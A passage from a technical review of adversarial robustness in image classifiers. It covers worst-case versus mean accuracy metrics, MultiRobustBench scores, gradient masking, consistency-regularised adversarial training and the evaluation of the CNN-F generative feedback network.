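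The PGD results already suggested that the search was failing on DINOv2, because a much larger budget hardly helped the attacker. Quadrupling the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered DINOv2's accuracy only from 16.7% to 14.4%, while the ResNet-50's fell from 46.8% to 23.9%.

Another check compares two budgets, one of which contains the other. A change with an L2 length of at most 0.3 cannot alter any single value by more than 0.3, so it also satisfies an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The L-infinity attacker has all the L2 attacker's options and many more, so a thorough L-infinity search should find at least as many errors as an L2 search.

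Wen and colleagues' results on TinyImageNet fail this check. Their defended network kept 44.37% accuracy under L-infinity PGD but only 16.23% under L2 PGD. If both budgets use the same pixel scale, its true accuracy under L-infinity attacks was at most 16.23%, so much of its apparent robustness to PGD came from an incomplete search, which gradient masking would cause.

### Mean accuracy and worst-case accuracy

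Even when attacks are perfectly executed, how models rank can depend on how researchers combine the results. Suppose two models face the same two attacks on the same ten images. Model A withstands attack 1 on images 1 to 8 and attack 2 on images 4 to 9, so it withstands both on images 4 to 8. Model B withstands both attacks on images 1 to 6. Model A ranks higher on average accuracy across the two attacks (70% to 60%), but Model B ranks higher on the share of images that withstand both (60% to 50%).

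| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Mean | Lowest single-attack accuracy | Worst-case accuracy over attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Model B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Model A has the higher mean accuracy, but Model B has the higher worst-case accuracy. The mean measures accuracy against an attacker who picks one of the two attacks at random and can't check whether it worked. An attacker who can try both and use whichever succeeds will defeat Model A on five images and Model B on four. This second attacker is usually more realistic in security, because an attacker with a copy of the model can test as many attacks as time allows.

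Worst-case accuracy can't be calculated from the accuracy on each attack alone. Model A's accuracy is 80% on attack 1 and 60% on attack 2, so its worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. It would be 60% if both images it misclassified under attack 1 were among the four it misclassified under attack 2, and 40% if the two groups didn't overlap. Researchers therefore need to record which images the model classifies correctly under each attack.

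UA2 is a mean, so a model can fail completely against one attack and still get a relatively high score. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern convolutional network, has a UA2 of 19.2%, well above the 1.6% of an ordinary ResNet-50. It kept 39.1% accuracy under Elastic but 0.0% under JPEG, so its worst-case accuracy over the core attacks is also zero. Kang and colleagues report the accuracy under each attack beside the mean, so readers can see this failure.

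Worst-case accuracy has drawbacks too. Adding an attack to a suite can only lower it or leave it unchanged, so scores from suites of different sizes are not comparable. A single attack that defeats every model also brings every score close to zero, which hides any differences between the defences.

### Scores relative to a reference model

*MultiRobustBench* deals with this last problem by adjusting for the difficulty of each attack. It runs its nine attack types at 20 strengths each, for 180 attacks in total, and adds the unaltered images as one more case. For every attack P, it divides the model's accuracy by acc*(P), the average accuracy of three ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on exactly that attack. The resulting competitiveness ratio (CR) has an average and a worst-case form:

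$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=100\times\operatorname*{mean}_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\times\min_{P}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

An average CR of 100 would mean that one model does as well, on average, as networks each trained on the attack being tested. A network larger than ResNet-18 could in principle exceed 100.

UAR, the early ImageNet-UA score, also uses a reference accuracy, but it adds up the accuracies over all strengths of an attack before dividing. Suppose the reference networks keep 80% accuracy at a low strength and 10% at a high one, while the model under test keeps 60% and 1%. The UAR is 100 × 61/90, or about 68. CR uses the ratio at each strength separately, which gives 75 and 10, so the average CR is 42.5 and the worst-case CR is 10. UA2 uses a single strength, so it would be either 60% or 1%.

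CR is therefore much more sensitive to failures under strong attacks. It is also more sensitive to noise under these attacks, because dividing by a small reference accuracy magnifies small errors in either number.

The worst-case CR is the lowest ratio for any single attack. Unlike worst-case accuracy over attacks, it does not account for whether different attacks succeed on different images. In the ten-image example, Models A and B would have the same worst-case CR if the reference networks did equally well on both attacks, although an attacker who can choose between the attacks defeats Model A on more images.

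Among the 16 models on the original leaderboard, one had the highest average CR, 67.76, and another had the highest worst-case CR, 3.30. Since no reference accuracy can exceed 100%, the second model was at most 3.3% accurate under at least one attack, while random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would be 10% accurate. The three models with the best worst-case scores also had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images, about 72%, so readers given only the robustness score would have missed this substantial loss of accuracy.

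Dividing accuracy by a reference value helps compare defences, but it can mislead someone deciding whether a model is safe to use. An attacker benefits from a successful attack even if no other model would have resisted it, so the unadjusted worst-case accuracy is more informative for that decision.

The benchmark also includes a stability constant, which is meant to separate an attack's novelty from its difficulty. It compares pairs of training and test attacks on which the reference networks' error rates differ by no more than three percentage points. For each pair, the change in the defended model's accuracy is divided by the difference in the reference error rates, and the constant is the largest of these ratios. A high value means that the model does much worse on some test attack than on a training attack of nearly the same difficulty.

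This constant comes close to measuring what people mean by generalising to unseen attacks, but its value is hard to interpret. A 20-point drop in accuracy gives a constant of 40 if the reference error rates differ by 0.5 percentage points, and 2,000 if they differ by 0.01. Among the models that lead the two rankings, the constant ranges from 1.75 to 5,823. The model with the lowest value was trained without any attacks, and few pairs of attacks qualify for comparison on it.

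Differences in training data and network size can also distort the rankings. The two models with the highest average CR both used extra training data. In a separate experiment with perceptual training, adding a million synthetic images raised the average CR but left the worst-case CR about the same. Smaller ResNets generally scored higher than larger ones. These results are further reasons to match data and network size when comparing a feedback-based defence with a static model.

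Unlike a strict held-out test, *MultiRobustBench* includes L2 attacks when it evaluates models trained on L2 attacks, some of them at budgets used in training. Its leaderboard does list what share of the attacks each model has seen. The benchmark excludes models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop while classifying, because its attacks may be inaccurate against them. This rules out many test-time defences.

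### Keeping held-out attacks out of tuning

A developer who never trains on a held-out attack can still fit a defence to it by choosing the settings that work best against it in the test, such as the number of passes through the training data (epochs). In the perceptual-training experiments, the average CR generally rose over the epochs while the worst-case CR fell. The elastic attack caused the fall, as the worst-case CR improved for every other attack type. A developer who saw this could stop training early and report a better worst-case CR, but the elastic attack would then have influenced the defence and would no longer be unseen.

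Developers can make such choices using the eleven spare attacks in ImageNet-UA instead of the core set, but some attacks in the two sets are similar. Whirlpool, a spare attack, warps the image by moving pixels, much as the core attack Elastic does. A developer could tune a defence on Whirlpool within the benchmark's rules and then test it on Elastic, which belongs to the same family. To hold out the whole family, the developer would also have to set Whirlpool aside.

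## Experiments with adversarial training, alone and with a consistency penalty

Adversarial training gives some protection against attack families it didn't include, but far less than against the training attack. A feedback-based defence has to beat this baseline to justify its extra computation. Kang and colleagues measured the baseline on ImageNet with the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA at medium budgets. Three of the networks below are ResNet-50s, and the last is a vision transformer (ViT), a newer design.

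| Test | ResNet-50, ordinary training | ResNet-50, L-infinity 8/255 | ResNet-50, L2 5 | ViT-base, L-infinity 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 76.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% | 76.8% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% | 52.6% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 26.3% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% | 47.2% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% |
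| Pixel | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% | 11.9% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 27.1% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 19.5% |
| Mean of the eight attacks | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 25.8% |

Both kinds of adversarial training raised the ResNet-50's mean accuracy under attack, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by at least 20 percentage points. Kang and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline for unseen attacks, but its advantage comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the L2-trained network averages 10.2% accuracy and the L-infinity-trained one 10.4%. Converting the JPEG attack's changes back into pixels roughly preserves their L2 length, so L2 training may have covered much of the range of changes that attack can make.

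The choice of network mattered more than the choice of norm. A ResNet-50 trained at 4/255, the same budget as the ViT, scored 7.9%, 18 points below the ViT. The developers may also have trained the two networks differently, but a gap this large could hide the effect of almost any added defence or be mistaken for it.

In an early version of the same study, Kang and colleagues found that raising the training budget can reduce robustness to unseen attacks. They used 100 ImageNet classes and averaged UAR scores over six held-out attacks: L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. A score of 100 would match networks trained on each attack separately. An ordinary network averaged 14.0, and one trained on L-infinity attacks at 4/255 averaged 42.3. Raising the training budget to 32/255 lowered the average to 31.8, even though the score against L-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1. The best L2-trained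 network averaged 50.7, about half of what specialised training achieves.

### Why protection against one change can cost protection against another

One explanation for these results is that different attacks make different features unreliable. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that no model can withstand both L-infinity and L1 attacks in a simple classification problem.

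In their problem, each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label most of the time. Each weak feature is random noise whose mean is shifted slightly towards the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.02 or −0.02, depending on the label. Their sum has a mean of +200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

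An L-infinity attacker who may shift every feature by 0.04 can turn a typical total of +200 into −200, but can't change the sign of the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can move the total by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore withstands the L-infinity attack and fails against the L1 attack, while a classifier that relies on the total does the opposite.

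Combining the features doesn't help. Inputs labelled +1 with their strong feature flipped follow exactly the same distribution as inputs labelled −1 with each weak feature raised by 0.04, so any rule that gets more of one group right gets more of the other wrong. Any classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is therefore at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar, slightly weaker limit for L-infinity attacks combined with small rotations and shifts.

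The theorem applies to every classifier on this problem, including those with feedback loops, but it doesn't cover real images. Tramèr and Boneh note that their distribution is much simpler than real data and doesn't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable. They expected trained networks to rely on superficial features that share some of the distribution's properties, and tested for the same trade-off on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

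### Training on several attacks at once

The obvious way to widen adversarial training is to include more attacks. Tramèr and Boneh tried two methods. "Avg" trains on one altered image from every attack, while "max" trains only on the one with the highest loss. *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (2020) describes a later variant, MSD, which builds a single altered image by choosing the most damaging kind of change at every step.

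On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used an L-infinity budget of 4/255, an L1 budget of 2000/255 (about 7.8), and rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. The table gives worst-case accuracy over each pair of attacks.

| Training | L-infinity and L1 | L-infinity and rotation |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, "avg" | 59.4% | 65.2% |
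| Both, "max" | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Limit set by separately trained networks | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The L-infinity-trained network kept 71.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks but lost nearly all of its protection when the attacker could rotate the image instead. Training on both attacks restored most of that protection, though accuracy was about five percentage points lower than that of specialised networks. Because these networks were trained on both test attacks, the result shows that one network can learn to withstand two known attacks, but not whether it would withstand a third.

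Models trained on two types of attack, but not on mixtures of them, can still be vulnerable when the two are combined. Tramèr and Boneh tested an attacker who divides the allowed perturbation between both types, for instance by rotating the image half as far and adding noise at half strength. Combining L-infinity and rotation attacks reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Combining L-infinity and L1 attacks reduced it only from 61.1% to 58.0%.

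The early ImageNet-UA experiments did hold out other attacks, but the results were discouraging. Kang and colleagues trained networks on L-infinity and L2 attacks together, using the "max" method. The best average over the six held-out attacks was 50.9, compared with 50.7 for L2 training alone, and joint training took twice the computation. Adding an attack to training could also weaken protection against one already included. A network trained on Elastic alone scored 91 against Elastic at the largest training budget, but one trained on Elastic and L-infinity attacks scored 43.

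The Meta Noise Generator, a generative approach, learns which alterations to use in training so that the classifier withstands several norms. Kang and colleagues report that it raised mean accuracy on unseen attacks from 21.4% to 51.1% on a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. However, elsewhere in the same paper, networks of the same design score 41.5% when trained on L-infinity attacks and 45.8% when trained on L2 attacks. Against those baselines, the gain is between five and ten points instead of thirty. Ordinary adversarial training also reached 51.2% and 51.5% with smaller training budgets and about a thousand times as many images, which a diffusion model had generated. Extra data can therefore help against unseen attacks as much as a specially designed training attack.

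### How training can create false robustness to other norms

Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together. It appeared to resist all three when they tested it with gradient-based attacks, but gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to about 50%.

They traced the problem to the network's first layer. Most pixels in MNIST images are black, with a value of zero, and the network had learned to ignore values below about 0.3, which was the L-infinity budget. An L-infinity attacker therefore couldn't affect the network by changing a black pixel. An L1 or L2 attacker could, by concentrating the budget on a single pixel and raising it well above 0.3. But a tiny increase from zero changes nothing, so the gradient there is zero and gives PGD no indication that a large increase would work.

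This is gradient masking, and it affected exactly the norms that the network's strongest defence did not cover. A network trained only on L-infinity attacks showed the same pattern. High accuracy under PGD in an unseen norm is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless researchers also try another kind of attack.

The standard L1 form of PGD changes only one pixel value per step, which makes it very inefficient. Tramèr and Boneh designed a replacement that changes many values at once, and used it in both training and testing.

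### Perceptual distance, augmentation and rejection

Perceptual adversarial training uses an image classifier's internal activations to estimate how similar two images look to people, and uses that estimate to limit the attack. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues found that this method raised a ResNet-50's mean accuracy on the core attacks to 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best network trained against norm-limited attacks. The improvement is modest, but it was measured on attacks held out from training.

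Ordinary data augmentation, which alters training images at random without attacking them, gave a larger gain on CIFAR-10. Kang and colleagues combined L-infinity training with PixMix, a method that blends training images with other pictures. Mean accuracy on the unseen attacks rose from 37.3% to 45.1% at a training budget of 4/255, and from 41.4% to 47.4% at 8/255. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, by two to three percentage points. PixMix without adversarial training reached only 15.0%, so it can't replace adversarial training. The fair baseline for a consistency method that uses augmentation is adversarial training with the same augmentation.

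Stutz and colleagues proposed confidence-calibrated adversarial training, in which a network learns to become less confident as an attack moves further from the original image. The system rejects any input on which the network's confidence is too low. They trained the network only on L-infinity attacks and reported greater robustness to larger L-infinity attacks and to attacks in other norms.

Allowing a system to reject images changes what its accuracy figures mean. Suppose it faces 100 attacked images, rejects 60 and labels 36 of the other 40 correctly. It makes only four errors, but it labels just 36 of the 100 images correctly. That may be excellent if the system can refer doubtful cases to a person, but useless if it must always answer. The attack also has to change, because an attacker now needs a wrong answer confident enough to pass the threshold.

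### A penalty for disagreement under attack

The closest controlled test of self-consistency in adversarial training comes from Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*. They make two random augmentations of each training image, attack each one separately, and penalise the network if its predictions for the two attacked images differ. The loss for an image x with label y is:

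$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{2} L\big(f(T_i(x)+\delta_i),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\Big(\hat f\big(T_1(x)+\delta_1\big)\,\Big\|\,\hat f\big(T_2(x)+\delta_2\big)\Big)$$

Here T₁ and T₂ are the augmentations, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes that an attack finds for each. The first term is ordinary adversarial training, averaged over the two images. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of label probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight λ is 1 in most of the experiments.

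The hat on f means the probabilities are sharpened before the comparison, by dividing the class scores by a temperature of 0.5. This squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. If the network predicts "cat" at 60% and "dog" at 40% for one attacked image, and the reverse for the other, sharpening turns 60% and 40% into about 69% and 31%. The penalty rises from about 0.02 to 0.08, so training pushes the network harder to make the two predictions agree.

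The penalty doesn't use the correct label, so two identical wrong predictions incur no penalty. Only the first term favours the right answer. Tack and colleagues argue that agreement is still informative because attacks tend to push an image towards the class that the network was already most likely to confuse with the correct one. For 77% of the attacked images that it misclassified, the network predicted the wrong class it had ranked highest for the unaltered image.

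The consistency penalty helped only when it compared predictions on attacked images. With the same augmentations and no penalty, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 55.2%. Penalising disagreement between predictions on attacked images raised it to 56.4%, while penalising disagreement between predictions on unattacked images lowered it to 53.1%. Agreement on unattacked images may not carry over to attacked ones.

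For the main experiments, Tack and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 using ten-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They augmented the images with AutoAugment, a collection of alterations such as crops, flips, colour changes and Cutout, which blanks out part of the image. They compared the result with ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). TRADES replaces the usual attack loss with a penalty on the difference between the network's predictions for an unaltered image and an attacked version of it. AWP attacks the network's weights as well as its inputs during training to reduce overfitting.

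| Test on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary adversarial training | TRADES | AWP | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 84.6% | 82.9% | 80.3% | 86.5% |
| L-infinity 8/255, PGD | 44.9% | 50.8% | 55.4% | 56.4% |
| L-infinity 8/255, AutoAttack | 40.4% | 46.3% | 49.6% | 48.6% |
| L-infinity 16/255, PGD | 19.2% | 24.2% | not given | 23.5% |
| L2 150/255, PGD | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.4% | 65.8% |
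| L2 300/255, PGD | 25.7% | 28.9% | 36.1% | 36.9% |
| L1 2000/255, PGD | 46.0% | 44.1% | 56.3% | 58.7% |
| L1 4000/255, PGD | 36.9% | 29.6% | 48.4% | 50.8% |

The consistency-trained network beat ordinary adversarial training in every row, by 11 to 14 percentage points under the unseen norms. The tests cover new norms and one larger budget but no attacks that bend or recolour the image, so they don't show protection against a clearly different attack family. As with Dai and colleagues' regulariser, the trained network is a static model, so standard attacks already target the whole defence.

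### Self-consistency, augmentation or less overfitting?

The ordinary network in the table was trained with only random crops and flips, while the consistency-trained network also had AutoAugment. Tack and colleagues measured the effects of AutoAugment and the penalty separately under the training attack, PGD. Adding AutoAugment without the penalty raised accuracy from 44.9% to 55.2%, and adding the penalty raised it to 56.4%, so augmentation accounted for about 90% of the gain.

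They don't give the same breakdown for the unseen norms, where it would matter most. A related result suggests the penalty's share could be larger there. On CIFAR-10 images with random corruptions such as blur and snow, augmentation alone lowered the mean corruption error from 24.0% to 23.4%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 22.1%, so the penalty accounted for about two-thirds of the total improvement. But these corruptions weren't optimised to fool the network, so they are only a rough guide to unseen attacks.

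Overfitting explains much of the rest. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images often peaks partway through and then declines while accuracy on the training images keeps rising. The table compares networks at the end of training, after the network trained without the penalty had declined. If training stops at each network's best point instead, the consistency penalty's advantage under AutoAttack shrinks from 8.1 percentage points to 1.4 on CIFAR-10, from 4.7 to 0.1 on CIFAR-100, and from 6.1 to 0.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. Avoiding this decline is useful, particularly when there is too little data to judge when to stop, but it is a different benefit from learning a signal that detects or resists new attacks.

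The comparison with AWP supports the same conclusion. AWP does not penalise disagreement between two views of an image, yet it achieved 67% to 93% of the consistency method's gains in the unseen norms on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet it achieved only 21% to 71%, which at first looks like evidence for self-consistency.

That difference comes from higher accuracy on unaltered images, not from better resistance to unseen attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, the consistency-trained network classified 50.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 40.3% for AWP, so it had more correct answers to lose. Under the larger L2 attack, it kept 61% of its correct answers, while the AWP network kept 67%. Across all three datasets and all four unseen-norm tests, AWP kept at least as large a share, to the nearest percentage point. The consistency method still gives more correct answers overall, which is what a user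 wants.

TRADES is another check because it penalises inconsistent predictions without relying on extra augmentation. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it improved accuracy by more than three points in both L2 tests and lowered it in both L1 tests, by 1.9 and 7.3 points. TRADES differs from the consistency penalty in what it compares, so these results don't establish how that penalty works, but they do show that penalising inconsistent predictions can raise accuracy against one unseen norm and lower it against another.

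With TRADES, AutoAugment alone left accuracy under AutoAttack almost unchanged, at 46.0%. Adding the consistency penalty raised it to 47.7%, but introducing AutoAugment only halfway through training, without the penalty, gave 48.5%.

### How far to trust the unseen-norm results

Tack and colleagues tested the unseen norms only with 100-step PGD, which probably overstates the gains. On the training norm, the penalty's gain was 11.5 percentage points under PGD but 8.1 under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. When they added the penalty to TRADES and measured disagreement with Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 53.6% under PGD but fell from 46.3% to 43.3% under AutoAttack. The network had become much less confident in its answers, which they suspect made it vulnerable to AutoAttack.

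The L1 results are the least reliable. On Tiny-ImageNet, doubling the L1 budget lowered the ordinary network's accuracy only from 33.3% to 31.6%, which suggests that the attack did not use the larger budget effectively. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network kept 46.0% accuracy at an L1 budget of 2000/255. At the same L1 budget, Tramèr and Boneh's L-infinity-trained network classified only 16.4% of images correctly under both L-infinity and L1 attacks. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ in size and training budget, and the lower figure covers two attacks. Still, a stronger L1 attack would probably reduce the accuracies in the table, and it might not reduce them equally.

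The effect was also weaker when Tack and colleagues switched to L2 training, at 128/255, and used a smaller set of augmentations. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the unseen L-infinity attack rose from 57.7% to 64.8% at 4/255, but only from 3.0% to 3.6% at 16/255. Against a larger L2 attack, it fell from 42.0% to 41.3%. On Tiny-ImageNet, every gain against unseen attacks was one percentage point or less.

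A different consistency penalty provides better evidence on new attack families. Dai and colleagues' regulariser pulls together the features of two altered versions of an image. When Kang and colleagues added it to perceptual adversarial training on the 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, mean accuracy on the core attacks rose from 26.2% to 29.5%. Here a separate team ran the test on new attack families and compared the results with those of the same training method without the penalty. The gain of 3.3 percentage points is small, but it is harder to attribute to augmentation than the much larger gains on CIFAR-10.

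## Experiments with networks that have generative feedback

The consistency penalties described so far act only during training, but CNN-F, the generative feedback network, also updates its prediction while it classifies an image. An attacker can therefore target either the first pass, before any correction, or the output of the full feedback loop, and CNN-F's measured robustness depends heavily on which one is attacked.

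### CNN-F trained on unaltered images

Huang and colleagues first tested CNN-F without adversarial training. In the first public version of their paper, they trained a small CNN-F with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on unaltered Fashion-MNIST images for 30 epochs. They then used FGSM and PGD-40 to attack it and an equivalent CNN without feedback. Averaged over five runs, CNN-F was considerably more accurate under attack. Both training and testing it with more feedback iterations increased its accuracy, especially at larger attack budgets.

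The networks had not been trained on either FGSM or PGD. The test's weakness is how the team attacked CNN-F. They tried an end-to-end attack, which calculates gradients through every iteration of the loop. Because AdaReLU and AdaPool jump between values and so have no usable gradient at some points, the team used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces such operations with smooth ones when calculating gradients. They also attacked only the first pass, ignoring the loop, and then gave the resulting images to the complete network. They reported the first-pass attack because it did more damage.

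An attacker who knows about the feedback loop should do at least as well as one who ignores it, because they can always use the same images. The end-to-end attack did worse, so its search must have missed some adversarial examples. Huang and colleagues attributed this to the gradients being approximate and to unrolling the loop, which makes the network several times deeper.

Reporting the stronger attack was reasonable, but that attack still treats the two networks differently. PGD attacks the CNN's final answer but only a preliminary answer from CNN-F, which the network then revises. An attack fits its changes closely to one function, so almost any later revision would undo some of the damage, even if the revision used nothing learned about natural images. This could also explain part of the increase in accuracy with more iterations. A fairer test would attack the output after each iteration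 separately.

A user also has to choose the number of iterations before knowing whether an image has been attacked. Huang and colleagues found that the best number was higher for PGD-40 and larger budgets than for weaker attacks. In slides about the work, they report that on CIFAR-10, further iterations raised accuracy on attacked images but lowered it on unaltered ones. A plot that uses the best number for each budget therefore overstates the accuracy a user would get.

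### CNN-F with adversarial training

The final paper's main results are for CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues used a Wide ResNet, a residual network with extra features in each layer, and trained it for 500 epochs on images altered by seven-step PGD (PGD-7) aimed at the first pass. At test time, they used either CNN-F's output from the last iteration or the average of its outputs over the iterations. The table gives accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, with the spread over three training runs for CNN-F.

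| Test attack | CNN | CNN-F, last iteration | CNN-F, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, first pass | 42.31% | 48.90% ± 1.30 | 48.72% ± 0.64 |
| PGD, end to end | 42.31% | 49.35% ± 2.55 | 55.02% ± 1.91 |
| SPSA, first pass | 66.61% | 68.75% ± 1.90 | 71.56% ± 2.03 |
| SPSA, end to end | 66.61% | 51.46% ± 3.22 | 58.83% ± 3.72 |
| Lowest of the attacks | 42.31% | 48.90% ± 1.30 | 48.72% ± 0.64 |

The CNN has only one pass, so both ways of aiming an attack are the same for it. Under a transfer attack, which was much weaker than PGD, CNN-F also kept 66.19% accuracy (last iteration) or 67.09% (averaged). Its accuracy on unaltered images was 78.68% and 80.27%, respectively.

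Measured by the lowest accuracy across the attacks, CNN-F beat adversarial training by about six and a half percentage points, several times the spread between runs. Its advantage on Fashion-MNIST was smaller. The improvement is real for the attacks that the team ran, but the experiments didn't test new attack families. Training and testing both used small L-infinity changes, so SPSA and the transfer attack differ from the training attack only in how they search for those changes.

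Even as a test of new search methods, the results are mixed. SPSA, which was not used in training, only queries the network, so it can attack the whole loop without BPDA. Under end-to-end SPSA, CNN-F was about 15 points less accurate than the CNN when it answered from the last iteration, and about eight points less when it averaged over iterations. An attacker who can only query the model might therefore find this version of CNN-F easier to fool than the ordinary network.

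### How thoroughly the end-to-end attacks searched

The SPSA results also cast doubt on the PGD results. Against the CNN, PGD left accuracy 24 points lower than SPSA did. Against the whole CNN-F loop, that gap shrank to between two and four points. Including the loop lowered accuracy under SPSA by 17 points for the last iteration and 13 for the average, but it didn't strengthen PGD at all.

SPSA most likely exploited weaknesses in the loop that PGD could not, because PGD's gradients were approximate. If so, an end-to-end attack with better gradients would push CNN-F's accuracy below 48.9%, perhaps far enough to remove its lead over the CNN. The table doesn't show whether this would happen, because 48.9% is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

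Huang and colleagues also varied how far back the feedback reaches. In the main results it reaches the fifth block. Sending it to an earlier block puts more of the network inside the loop.

| Feedback reaches | Output | PGD, first pass | PGD, end to end | SPSA, first pass | SPSA, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 3 | Last | 46.03% | 60.48% | 68.43% | 64.14% |
| Block 3 | Averaged | 45.61% | 67.44% | 68.75% | 70.15% |
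| Block 4 | Last | 47.97% | 56.40% | 69.90% | 58.75% |
| Block 4 | Averaged | 47.03% | 63.59% | 70.42% | 65.63% |

End-to-end PGD performed worse as the loop contained more layers. With feedback to block 3 and averaging, accuracy was 22 points higher under end-to-end PGD than under the attack that ignored the loop, so end-to-end PGD was missing adversarial examples that the simpler attack had found.

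The same setting also provides the most favourable evidence for CNN-F, which beat the CNN under every attack in the table, with 45.61% against 42.31% for PGD and at least 68.75% against 66.61% for SPSA. A longer loop may make the network harder to fool, or it may only make it harder for attacks to find the images that fool it. SPSA does little to distinguish these explanations because it compares outputs at nearby points, and AdaReLU's jumps can make such comparisons erratic. An independent team would need to try smoother approximations, many restarts, and attacks that start from images that already fool the first pass.

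Huang and colleagues also varied the weight that training gives to errors on unaltered images. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.05, accuracy under end-to-end PGD averaged 56.93% over three runs, with a spread of 9.20 points. The spread under first-pass PGD was 1.72 points. End-to-end PGD is a poor basis for ranking defences if its success varies this much between near-identical networks.

Raising the weight further, to 0.5, increased accuracy on unaltered images to 82.14% and accuracy under end-to-end PGD to 59.16%, but lowered accuracy under first-pass PGD to 45.98%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a user might prefer this version when attackers have no access to the network's intermediate outputs and so must attack end to end. This argument depends on keeping the weights secret, because anyone with a copy can calculate the intermediate outputs. An attacker without a copy could still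 use SPSA on the whole system. Under that attack, this version had 59.53% accuracy when it answered from the last iteration, seven points below the CNN.

### The lowest accuracy is not the worst case

The last row of the main table shows the lowest average accuracy under any single attack. Worst-case accuracy, which counts an input as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, would be lower unless the strongest attack succeeds on every input where any other attack does.

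CNN-F's two PGD results show how large the difference could be. When CNN-F answered from its last iteration, it scored 78.7% on unaltered images. First-pass PGD lowered that by about 30 points, and end-to-end PGD lowered it by about 29. Worst-case accuracy over the two attacks would be nearly 49% if they succeeded on the same images, and about 20% if they succeeded on entirely different ones. The true figure is probably much nearer the top of this range, since some images are easier to attack by any method, but it can't be calculated from the paper's averages.

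Measuring worst-case accuracy across both attacks would probably narrow the gap between CNN-F and the CNN. First-pass and end-to-end PGD target different functions in CNN-F, so an attacker gains something by trying both. The CNN has only one function to attack, so running PGD on it twice gains little. The paper also reports no AutoAttack result. Running AutoAttack on the first pass would have been straightforward and would have shown whether the static part of the network was as robust as PGD suggested.

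### Feedback or extra training losses?

CNN-F differs from the CNN in its reconstruction losses as well as its feedback loop. These losses could make the network's ordinary layers more robust even if the loop did nothing at test time.

Before publication, a reviewer of the paper by Huang and colleagues asked for a feedforward network trained with analogous losses, so that readers could tell whether the extra constraints explained the results. The team replied that these losses act on the feedback signals and so have no feedforward counterpart. That is true of the exact losses, but a close substitute exists. For example, Dai and colleagues' consistency regulariser made a static network more robust. A static network trained to match the features of attacked and unaltered images would have been a useful control.

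Another control would be to switch off the feedback in the trained CNN-F. Comparing this static version under direct attack with the full version under the strongest possible attack would show how much feedback adds to robustness after training. First-pass PGD is the right attack for the static version, but the table gives accuracies for the output after feedback.

A gain of six or seven points is also possible without feedback at test time. In Tack and colleagues' experiments at the same budget, the static methods TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation beat ordinary adversarial training under PGD by 5.9 and 10.5 points, respectively. Those experiments used a different network, so they don't show that either method would beat CNN-F.

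Overfitting may account for part of the difference, because 500 epochs is long enough for robust accuracy to pass its peak. In the first version of the paper, Huang and colleagues reported that training CNN-F on both attacked and unaltered images reduced overfitting. If the CNN had passed its peak when training ended, stopping each network at its peak would shrink the difference, as it did for Tack and colleagues' consistency penalty.

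Raising the weight on unaltered images from 0.05 to 0.5 also lowered CNN-F's accuracy under first-pass PGD, by 2.9 points for the last iteration and 4.1 for the average. If CNN-F and the CNN used different values for this weight, the difference could produce about half of the reported gain. The main results also use the best of the five combinations of feedback depth and weight that the paper lists. This choice favours CNN-F, although even the worst of the five kept 44.60% accuracy, 2.3 points more than the CNN.

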